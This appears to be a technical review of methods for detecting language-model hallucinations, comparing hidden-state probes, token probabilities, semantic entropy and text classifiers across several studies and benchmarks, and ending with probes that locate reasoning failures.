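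Test sets of pure noise and clear readings leave out the hardest audio, in which speech is mixed with pauses and background sound. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which Whisper invented text disproportionately often for people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially when their recordings had long pauses. A model trained to stay silent over noise might also drop faint or halting speech, and neither test set would reveal it. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a more suitable test. It takes 80 recordings that Whisper transcribes correctly and adds sounds before and after the speech, with and without overlap, to make 416,000 files.

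## Checking whether the probe adds anything to the text and the output probabilities

LaBSE, which compares only a sentence and its translation, detected hallucinations better overall than methods that used the translator's internals. A chat model's hidden states could also be unnecessary for detecting unreliable output, and a probe's AUROC alone can't show whether they are needed.

The usual reason to expect more from hidden states is that the model computes its answer from them. Take a question that the model must answer with YES or NO. If $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two words, the difference between their logits, called the margin, is

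$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h^{(L)})$$

With greedy decoding, the model answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero and NO otherwise. Many hidden states give the same margin, and many margins give the same word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, conclude that the best possible detector reading the final hidden state does at least as well as the best one reading the margin, which does at least as well as the best one reading the word.

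This argument guarantees less than it seems to. A linear probe trained on a few hundred answers may fall far short of the best possible detector. Anyone with the model's weights can also recompute every hidden state from the prompt and answer in one pass, so, strictly speaking, the states contain nothing that the full text doesn't. Any advantage they have comes from the model having already related the text to what it learned in training. Finding out whether this helps a particular probe requires comparing it experimentally with detectors that need less compute.

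### Five controls

Each control should use the same answers, labels and division into training and test data as the probe.

The baseline that needs the least compute uses only the length and format of the answer. Wrong answers may be longer than right ones or break off early, and a probe can easily detect this. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) checked this on RAGTruth, the human-labelled answers that Sun and colleagues used to test ReDeEP. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared answers only with others of similar length, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success.

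A detector can also do well by recognising hard questions, without examining any answer. In one of the experiments by Villuri and colleagues, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted errors on new kinds of problem better than any probe that read the hidden states before the answer began. A warning about hard questions may still be useful, but it doesn't require access to the model. (Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes difficulty altogether.)

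The third control is a text-only classifier that reads the prompt and the answer. It has to be a good one, because the probe's measured advantage depends on which classifier it is compared with. Rathmayr and colleagues ran two on the same RAGTruth answers. MiniCheck, a general checker, scored 0.663, and LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth's own labels, scored 0.864. Their probe beat MiniCheck by 0.23 and LettuceDetect by 0.03.

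Token probabilities come next. The simplest score is the average log probability of the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t)$$

The average log probability of the output needs no training, so it is a weak baseline for a probe trained on labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that this average had an AUROC of 0.56 on HaluBench, a set of question-answering examples. A small classifier trained on the minimum, variance and slope of the same log probabilities scored 0.76. A fair comparison therefore also trains a classifier on the output probabilities.

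The most expensive control is semantic entropy, the measure of how widely the meanings of sampled answers are spread. Suppose that a bank's assistant answers "When does my new card become active?" ten times. Seven answers mean "when you activate it in the app" and three mean "when it arrives". The entropy is

$$H = -0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

This score describes the question, so all ten answers get the same score, whether they are right or wrong. To score a single answer, a developer could use minus the log of its group's share, which is 0.36 for the first group and 1.20 for the second.

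To avoid generating the extra samples, some developers train a semantic entropy probe, which predicts $H$ from the hidden states of a single answer. If such a probe fails, the sampled score may still work.

### Twenty-two detectors on six test sets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six test sets using Llama-3.3-70B. They then ran four of the methods on 11 more models, using two of the test sets. Their text control measures how similar the words of the false answer are to those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words.

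They also introduced a probe called DRIFT. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the model, and fits a logistic regression to the differences between layers. These are some of the AUROC scores for the 70B model:

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
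| Average log probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Classifier trained on log probabilities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA (a probe on one layer) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

HaluEval supplies a correct and a false answer to each question. Similarity of wording is enough to predict almost all of the labels, so DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 doesn't show that the probe needs hidden states. DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions.

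The strongest evidence for probes in this study comes from HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT both scored about 0.91 there with the 70B model, and averaged 0.88 over all twelve models. A version of DRIFT that simply joined the layers' states did equally well, so the differences between layers added nothing. The gain over the text control was about 0.14, and over the trained classifier on log probabilities 0.15. (A diagram in the paper puts the text control near 0.50 on HaluBench, but the tables give 0.77.)

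Even the gain of 0.14 may overstate what the probes add, because the text control isn't a classifier trained on the answers, and a good classifier could have scored higher. An operator also couldn't run the control on live traffic, because it uses the reference answer. The control is defined to give one number for a pair of answers, and it is unclear how this becomes a separate score for each.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is close to guessing. But in their results, a probe called PRISM scored 0.39, and another, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, scored 0.78. The 0.78 would be a clear success if it is correct, yet they leave it out of their conclusion.

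There are other reasons to be careful with individual numbers from this study. Different tables give DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a medical test set, as 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40. The technical notes also describe greedy decoding for all generation, which would make ten sampled answers to one question identical, so any method that depends on disagreement between samples would fail. Both of the study's semantic entropy methods are probes that predict the entropy, so their scores of 0.49 to 0.67 don't measure how well semantic entropy works when it is computed from samples.

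### A near-perfect score from the first block

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives an example of results on a flawed test set. It tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and weights compressed to 4 bits. For each question, the model reads one answer from the benchmark at a time, and a probe reads the hidden state at the answer's last token. On HaluEval's questions, linear probes scored 0.997 or 0.998 with all three models.

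A much cruder signal also did well. Aiersilan measured the entropy of the last token's attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention widely:

$$E = -\sum_j \alpha_{tj}\log \alpha_{tj}$$

In the first block, the average over heads had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Attention in this block uses token embeddings and positions, before any context has entered the hidden states, so it can match words but can hardly check a claim against a passage.

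Answer length could produce the same result. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\log n$. With a 100-token prompt, the entropy is 4.63 for a three-token answer and 4.79 for a 20-token answer. If the false answers were always longer, this entropy would give an AUROC of 1 while measuring only length. Aiersilan suggests instead that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Either way, a program that counts tokens or shared words might do as well as the probes, and the study doesn't compare them with one.

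On TruthfulQA, by contrast, attention entropy scored at most 0.60 while the linear probes scored 0.90 to 0.92, so the same shortcut doesn't explain those results. But each test set had only 80 answers, and the reported layer is the one that scored best on those answers.

Sampling-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54 throughout. They had little chance of doing better, because the model sampled new answers from the question alone, while the labels applied to the benchmark's answers. If a question has one true and one false answer in the benchmark, both get the same expected score. Aiersilan attributes these results to this mismatch, not to a general failure of sampling methods.

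SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, while Aiersilan's very similar probe was almost perfect. This difference is harder to explain, because if the wording reveals the label, a probe should be able to predict it easily. The two studies used different models and may have arranged the prompts differently.

### Answers that the tested model did not write

A monitor has to detect errors in text the model is generating, but many test sets use text from other sources. RAGTruth's answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which is among the twelve models Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. If they used RAGTruth's answers, they measured how well a model's hidden states reveal errors in other models' writing. If they had Llama-3.3-70B write new answers but kept the old labels, the labels would no longer match the text, and its scores should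 be near chance.

The tested models probably did not write HaluBench's answers either, although the paper describes it as a set that models answer freely. The paper lists exactly 250 sound and 250 faulty answers, and twelve models writing their own answers would be very unlikely to all produce that split. One of the paper's methods also scored 0.97 on HaluBench, and the paper says that method requires a supplied answer.

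Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer some evidence that this matters. They fed true and false answers from three test sets to three models with about 7 billion parameters, using a paired design that keeps question difficulty from predicting the label. Length predicted the label with an AUROC of at most 0.61, while a logistic regression on the best layer averaged 0.952.

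To find out how simple the signal is, they computed the average hidden state for true answers, $\mu_0$, and for false ones, $\mu_1$. They then scored each answer by its position along the line between the two averages:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s(h) = \delta \cdot h$$

This score alone had an AUROC of 0.834. Adding a nonlinear layer to the full probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. Developers working with supplied answers therefore seem to have little reason to use complicated probes.

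Lee and colleagues also removed the direction $\delta$ from every hidden state, and the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the shift between averages dominates the signal. But a logistic regression would fail here whatever the rest of the signal looked like. Once the two classes have the same average, the slope of the training loss is zero when all the weights are zero. That point is the loss's only minimum, so training settles there and the regression gives every answer the same score. The 0.834 is therefore much better evidence.

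In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues took a direction learned from TruthfulQA's supplied answers and used it to score 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe on the supplied answers. The directions that separated true from false answers in the two settings were almost at right angles. This is the most important result for a monitor. Although it covers only one model and one set of questions, a developer who trains a probe on ready-made answers should expect to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, on the model's own answers.

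### A verdict on the wrong side of the threshold

Villuri and colleagues used a task in which the answer alone does not reveal the verdict. A model is given premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer in one word whether the conclusion follows. There are 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and each invalid one changes one element of a valid conclusion's meaning. The problems use 30 proof structures, and the researchers always tested a probe on a structure that was not in its training data.

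Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The margin between the YES and NO logits had an AUROC of 0.887, so the output probabilities also helped distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, even though the answers did not.

A model can always say YES and still rank the conclusions well. Suppose the margin is +6 for every valid conclusion and +4 for every invalid one. Both are above zero, so the model always answers YES. Yet every valid conclusion has a higher margin than every invalid one, so the AUROC is 1, and moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would make every answer right.

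Real margins overlap. For the 0.6B model, the averages of the two groups were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.72}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.72}{2}\right) \approx 0.81$$

Villuri and colleagues measured almost exactly these values. A single threshold, fitted on the other proof structures, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by re-centering the margins around zero.

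The advantage of the probe over the margin almost disappeared in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Reported gain from the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem. A probe would have added very little on this task for an operator with access to the logits.

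A text-only classifier could not have replaced the probe as easily. A score based on shared words reached an AUROC of 0.759, and a classifier on a general text encoder reached 0.642. But some of the probe's success came from the conclusions themselves. When the researchers removed the premises, the probe's AUROC for the 0.6B model was still 0.817, probably because many of the altered sentences sounded implausible. For conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the probe was using some information about the logic in those cases.

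The hidden states sometimes contain noticeably more information than the logits. In a second task, the 0.6B model had to check where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task. With four to six moves, both scored close to chance.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave accuracies of 63% to 83% on others. An operator would need to refit it whenever the instructions changed, which takes little effort but is easy to forget. The YES-NO margin also has no direct equivalent for a long answer, where the model chooses hundreds of tokens and most of them have no bearing on whether the answer is true.

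### Surface features in free generation

When models write out their conclusions instead of judging them, the text can be more informative than the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues had two language models grade the written conclusions, then trained one classifier on hidden states and another on ten visible features, such as length, format and whether the answer was complete. For the 4B model under strict grading, the AUROC was 0.947 with the visible features and 0.818 with the hidden states, and combining them gave no improvement.

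This is because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion. Under strict grading, only 5.5% of the answers were correct. A bank's assistant is more likely to fail with a fluent sentence, so these features would help much less there. Still, the experiment shows that a good probe score in free generation isn't enough to establish that the model has hidden knowledge of its errors.

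Labels can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier version of the experiment counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the expected words. With those labels, probes scored 0.856 on new problem types and visible features scored 0.870. A keyword-based label depends partly on the form of the answer, so any detector that is sensitive to form can predict it. Testing on new problem types doesn't fix this, because their labels have the same flaw.

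### Opposite results on RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues asked whether a probe needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. In their method, a second model, the observer, reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer in one pass. The probe takes the observer's hidden states at a layer just past the middle, averages them over the answer's tokens and applies a logistic regression to the average.

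With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the AUROC was 0.894, and a 3B version reached 0.879. These scores come from RAGTruth, the same corpus on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu found probes to be no better than guessing:

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.46 (SAPLMA), 0.47 (DRIFT) | 0.879 to 0.894 |
| Training answers | about 400 | 15,090 |
| Test answers | about 100 | 2,700 |
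| Model that the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit weights | four models of 3B to 14B, 16-bit weights |

With about 100 test answers, a detector with no signal would often score 0.06 above or below 0.5. Most of the spread between 0.43 and 0.57 could therefore be noise, but the fall from 0.894 to 0.47 is too large to be noise.

The amount of training data probably explains some of DRIFT's poor result on RAGTruth. DRIFT has 49,164 features for the 70B model, far more than the number of training answers. Even with 15,090 answers, the probe on the 14B observer scored only 0.801 until Rathmayr and colleagues limited its capacity. But DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench with about 400 training answers, so something else may have gone wrong on RAGTruth, such as a mismatch between answers and labels. In the ReDeEP experiments, SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth. These results count against the claim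 that hidden-state detectors cannot work on RAGTruth.

The figure of 0.894 somewhat overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations. GPT-4's answers contained hallucinations 9% of the time and Mistral 7B's 56% of the time, so a detector scores higher if it can distinguish which model wrote the answer. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's answers separately, the probe's average AUROC was 0.857, against 0.826 for the text-only classifier LettuceDetect, which is still an advantage of about 0.03. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave an AUROC of 0.924 on the full set, so each must catch some errors that the other misses.

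They also asked each observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. Its AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 lower than the probe's on the same observer. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed one can't explain the gap. The output probabilities were much less informative than the hidden states in this task. But the researchers tried only one prompt and trained nothing on its result, while they trained the probe on thousands of labelled answers.

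### What another model's hidden states imply

An observer model receives only the generating model's text, so a probe on the observer's hidden states monitors the generating model from text alone. Rathmayr and colleagues found that leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues had already found that their probes performed only slightly worse on text written by other models.

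In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared detectors that read the hidden states of Mistral 7B, which wrote the answers, with detectors that read those of an outside observer, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters). The detectors had to find the first token of each hallucination in Mistral's answers, again from RAGTruth. Gupta and Buscaldi scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing equals the share of tokens that start a hallucination, here 0.005.

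| Detector on the hidden states | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label constraints | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label constraints | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The label constraints keep the detector's labels consistent, so it can't mark an error as continuing before it has begun. The smaller observer, SmolLM2, did better than Mistral's own states with these constraints but worse without them. The test set contained only 57 first tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each detector once. In a separate test, choosing layers at random rather than by their usual method raised one detector's score from 0.330 to 0.380. That change is larger than the 0.021 gap between the best results for Mistral and SmolLM2, so the comparison looks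 more like a tie than a win for the observer.

The results from Obeso and colleagues had already cast doubt on the idea that a probe relies on information found only inside the model that made the mistakes, and a tie between the two probes adds to that doubt. SmolLM2 didn't write the answers, so both probes may be detecting something any competent reader could find, such as a detail that the document doesn't support. Checking answers with an observer is also fast, taking 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on Rathmayr and colleagues' hardware.

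These results don't rule out private self-knowledge, because Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the generating models' own states, and both observer comparisons use answers that a reader can check against a document. The generating model's own states should have the greatest advantage when the model answers from memory, because those states might reflect a gap in its training that the observer doesn't share. To test this, researchers would need two models of similar ability that can recall different facts, and probes on both models' hidden states for the same answers.

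## Confident errors, unfamiliar material and long reasoning

When a model answers from memory, its hidden states may show that it has learned little about the subject. But a model can also be wrong because of something it has learned. Suppose a bank's assistant has no help page to consult, and most banks in its training data activate cards by phone. The assistant may then write "by phone" for a bank that uses an app, and its hidden states may look much like those behind a correct answer. A probe that detects other errors well could miss this one.

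### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama's name often occurs near Chicago in training text, so the model has a strong association to follow, but it leads to the wrong answer here. (The paper's example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself a mistake of this kind, because he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

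They call such errors associated hallucinations. If a model has learned almost nothing about a person, it has no association to follow but still produces a plausible name or date, which they call an unassociated hallucination.

Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how far the output distribution moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They labelled an error "associated" if the distribution moved further than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

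They then corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, one layer at a time. The same layers mattered for correct answers and associated errors, but the effects on unassociated errors were much weaker. By layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. This is probably because little information arrives from the name, so the state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which many questions share, and a probe can easily learn to recognise such states.

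Cheang and colleagues tested each detector on one type of error at a time, with equal numbers of correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B the AUROC scores were:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
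| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The hidden states contain some information about associated errors, but not enough for a dependable alarm. The score of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, while the output probability is not. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. Training on both types together didn't solve the problem, and it lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

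An ordinary test would hide much of this weakness. With one set of correct answers, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its scores on the two types of error, weighted by how common they are. Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a detector with the scores in the top row would have an overall AUROC of

$$0.16 \times 0.69 + 0.84 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89$$

The share of associated errors also depends on whom users ask about. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on questions about the least popular people and about 29% on questions about the most popular. A test set full of obscure names would therefore overstate how well a probe works on questions about well-known people.

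Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They grouped the errors that depend heavily on the name, then found that this group resembles correct answers, which also depend on the name. They acknowledge this for attention and offer the hidden-state interventions as independent evidence, but these aren't fully independent, because blocking attention to the name also changes the last token's hidden state. Still, the sorting did not guarantee that the answer's probability would be useless for detecting associated errors. The finding also fits the experiments on known-entity features, which respond to a familiar name whether or not the model has the requested fact.

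The same weakness appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to errors of that type, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It refused questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%.

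These experiments tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short facts about people. They don't show how common associated errors are in long answers.

### Scientist QA

A model can also give a wrong answer even when it can state every fact it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people with similar careers, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the right answer is Witten.

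At a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 24% of questions. Hu and colleagues also asked it, in separate conversations, about the deciding fact for each scientist, such as whether Einstein had won the prize. It answered both of these questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

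Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a correct line of inference and a shortcut that is more common in the training data. Let $\pi_*$ and $\pi_s$ be how common the two are, and $c_*$ and $c_s$ the probability that each produces its own answer. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \cdot \frac{c_s}{c_*}$$

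If the shortcut is three times as common and $c_s = c_*$, the wrong answer is about three times as likely. This assumes that the prompt doesn't make either line of inference more plausible, which is close to assuming that the deciding fact has no effect on the model's answer, though an extended version allows the prompt a limited effect. The researchers couldn't measure the frequencies, because the training data aren't public. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest.

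These errors are hard to detect without evidence. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the SAPLMA probe had an AUROC of 0.657 and semantic entropy had 0.528, with four other detectors scoring between them. Semantic entropy fails when a model is consistently wrong. If all ten sampled answers name Einstein, the entropy is zero, and it would also be zero if all ten named Witten. On questions for which Llama could state both facts, a probe modelled on Aiersilan's had an AUROC of 0.730, so the hidden states again contain some useful information.

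MiniCheck, the text checker, reached 0.987 when it could compare both scientists' full profiles. Hu and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair because the other detectors saw no profiles. The questions were also written from those profiles, so any checker that can read them well can find the answer. Still, the result suggests that a bank should start by checking answers against its help page, if that page gives the correct activation method. This is likely to catch a confident wrong answer such as "by phone" more reliably than a probe would.

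### New subjects and planted errors

A probe can also fail because the text it monitors differs from the text it was trained on. The neuron classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested lost 0.22 in average AUROC on new domains, but the tasks changed along with the subjects, so the new subjects may not explain the whole drop. The probe from Obeso and colleagues transferred well to maths.

A bank could measure how a change of subject affects a probe by training it on questions about cards and loans, then testing it on mortgage questions in the same format. It should compare the score with that of a probe trained on mortgage questions and tested on the same answers. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that mortgage errors are hard to detect.

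The origin of the errors may matter as much as the subject. Developers often create training data by planting errors in correct text, as Azaria and Mitchell did by swapping values between rows of a table. The model would often not have generated the planted value, such as "telegram" in "Activate your new card by telegram". A probe trained on such examples can succeed by detecting text to which the model assigns low probability. This is little help with the model's own errors, since under greedy decoding every token of a wrong answer was the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

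*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides some evidence of this problem. Kirin trained probes to rank candidate answers from public datasets, in which many of the wrong maths and coding answers were corrupted versions of correct ones. The best probe's first choice was among the best candidates 64% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. But when Kirin used ranking probes to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing.

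This second test covers only 16 questions, and the candidate answers differed from the model's own in other ways besides how the errors arose. But its result agrees with the pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which a direction learned from supplied answers failed on answers the model generated itself. Changing the model slightly reduced accuracy much less. Ranking probes trained on one version of the model came within 0.028 of the accuracy of probes trained on two related versions.

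### Predicting the outcome of a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write many steps before answering, so a monitor has more time to intervene. As Kirin notes, earlier work found that probes could predict whether an intermediate answer in a reasoning trace was correct, so a system can stop the reasoning early. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) is one such study. Predicting the result before the model has stated any answer is harder, and a test of this can easily measure the wrong thing.

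Kirin originally stopped reading at the line where the model gave its final answer. A later audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions found that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of them. A probe could therefore score well by checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

The new tests use only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and leave out texts in which a detector finds a stated answer. They were run on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 blocks four times for each token. Each block therefore produces four hidden states per token, and a developer has to choose a loop as well as a layer. In the ranking experiment, a probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.40 on the first loop, 0.56 on the second and 0.63 on the third, so the first loop is a poor place to attach a probe.

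Each logic question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. On the first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens read. But prompt length and the number of proof steps, both known before the model writes anything, together achieved 0.686.

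Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including its proof length and which option was correct. These facts and the token probabilities together scored 0.681, while the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised its score to 0.734. The gain of 0.053 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may add a little or nothing once difficulty is known.

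### Comparing answers to the same question

An AUROC calculated across questions can be high even if a detector can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose that a model answers an easy question ten times, with eight right answers and two wrong ones, and a hard question ten times, with two right and eight wrong. A detector recognises only which question is hard, and gives all ten answers to that question the same high score. There are 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in 64 of them, and the two tie in 32, so

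$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{64 + 0.5 \times 32}{100} = 0.80$$

Within either question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a stronger test. The subject, prompt and difficulty are the same for both answers, so only something that happened while the model was answering can separate them.

Kirin ran this test on 73 pairs from 43 held-out questions in the second set. The table gives the results beside the AUROC across questions:

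| Detector reading the first 48 tokens | Across questions | Within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Both combined | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| Text classifier using word frequencies | – | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the text | – | 0.72 |

The baseline and the probe perform almost equally well across questions, but only the probe does clearly better than chance at comparing answers to the same question, since facts about a question can't distinguish between its answers. The hidden states contain information beyond the question's difficulty, but the text classifiers do about as well as the probe, so an operator might not need the hidden states to use this signal.

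The probe may also mostly detect when the model is about to answer too soon, rather than whether its reasoning is sound in general. In a larger set of 237 pairs, Kirin found that the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one in 78% of pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so the finding needs confirming on new questions.

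The result may not extend beyond these logic questions or this version of the model. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on school maths problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of Ouro, and both confidence intervals include chance (50%). Within-question tests also need questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which leaves little data when a model is nearly always right.

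### Finding the step where the reasoning failed

An operator who knows that a chain of reasoning will fail still needs to know where to restart it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find the step after which the model could no longer recover. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems and divided each reasoning trace into steps of at least 400 tokens.

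To label the failing step, they restarted the model from different points in a trace and recorded the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. If $V_t$ is that share after step $t$, the best value still to come is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The failing step is the first one at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the shares after steps 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the problem alone. The failing step is 3, not 1, because the model could still reach the correct answer from step 2. If $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less at step 0, the problem is probably too hard for the model. If $V_t^*$ never falls to 0.1, the wrong answer is a near miss, and another attempt from the same point might succeed.

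A probe trained only on whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. This was slightly better than a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, which scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B.

The probe was also worst at detecting some of the most serious failures. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of the traces that had failed at a particular step as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with only 47% of near misses. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong approach shows fewer signs of doubt, but the experiments don't test this. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained with the success rates of continuations as labels, gave near misses the higher scores. The two probes differed in several other ways, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the labels.

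For finding the failing step, the main competitor was a rule that looks only at the number of steps. For a trace with $L$ steps it predicts

$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a fraction fitted to other traces. With 21 steps and $f = 0.75$, it predicts step 15. Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled one, so here any failing step from 13 to 17 would count. The rule is hard to beat because failures tend to come late. The median failing step was 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B.

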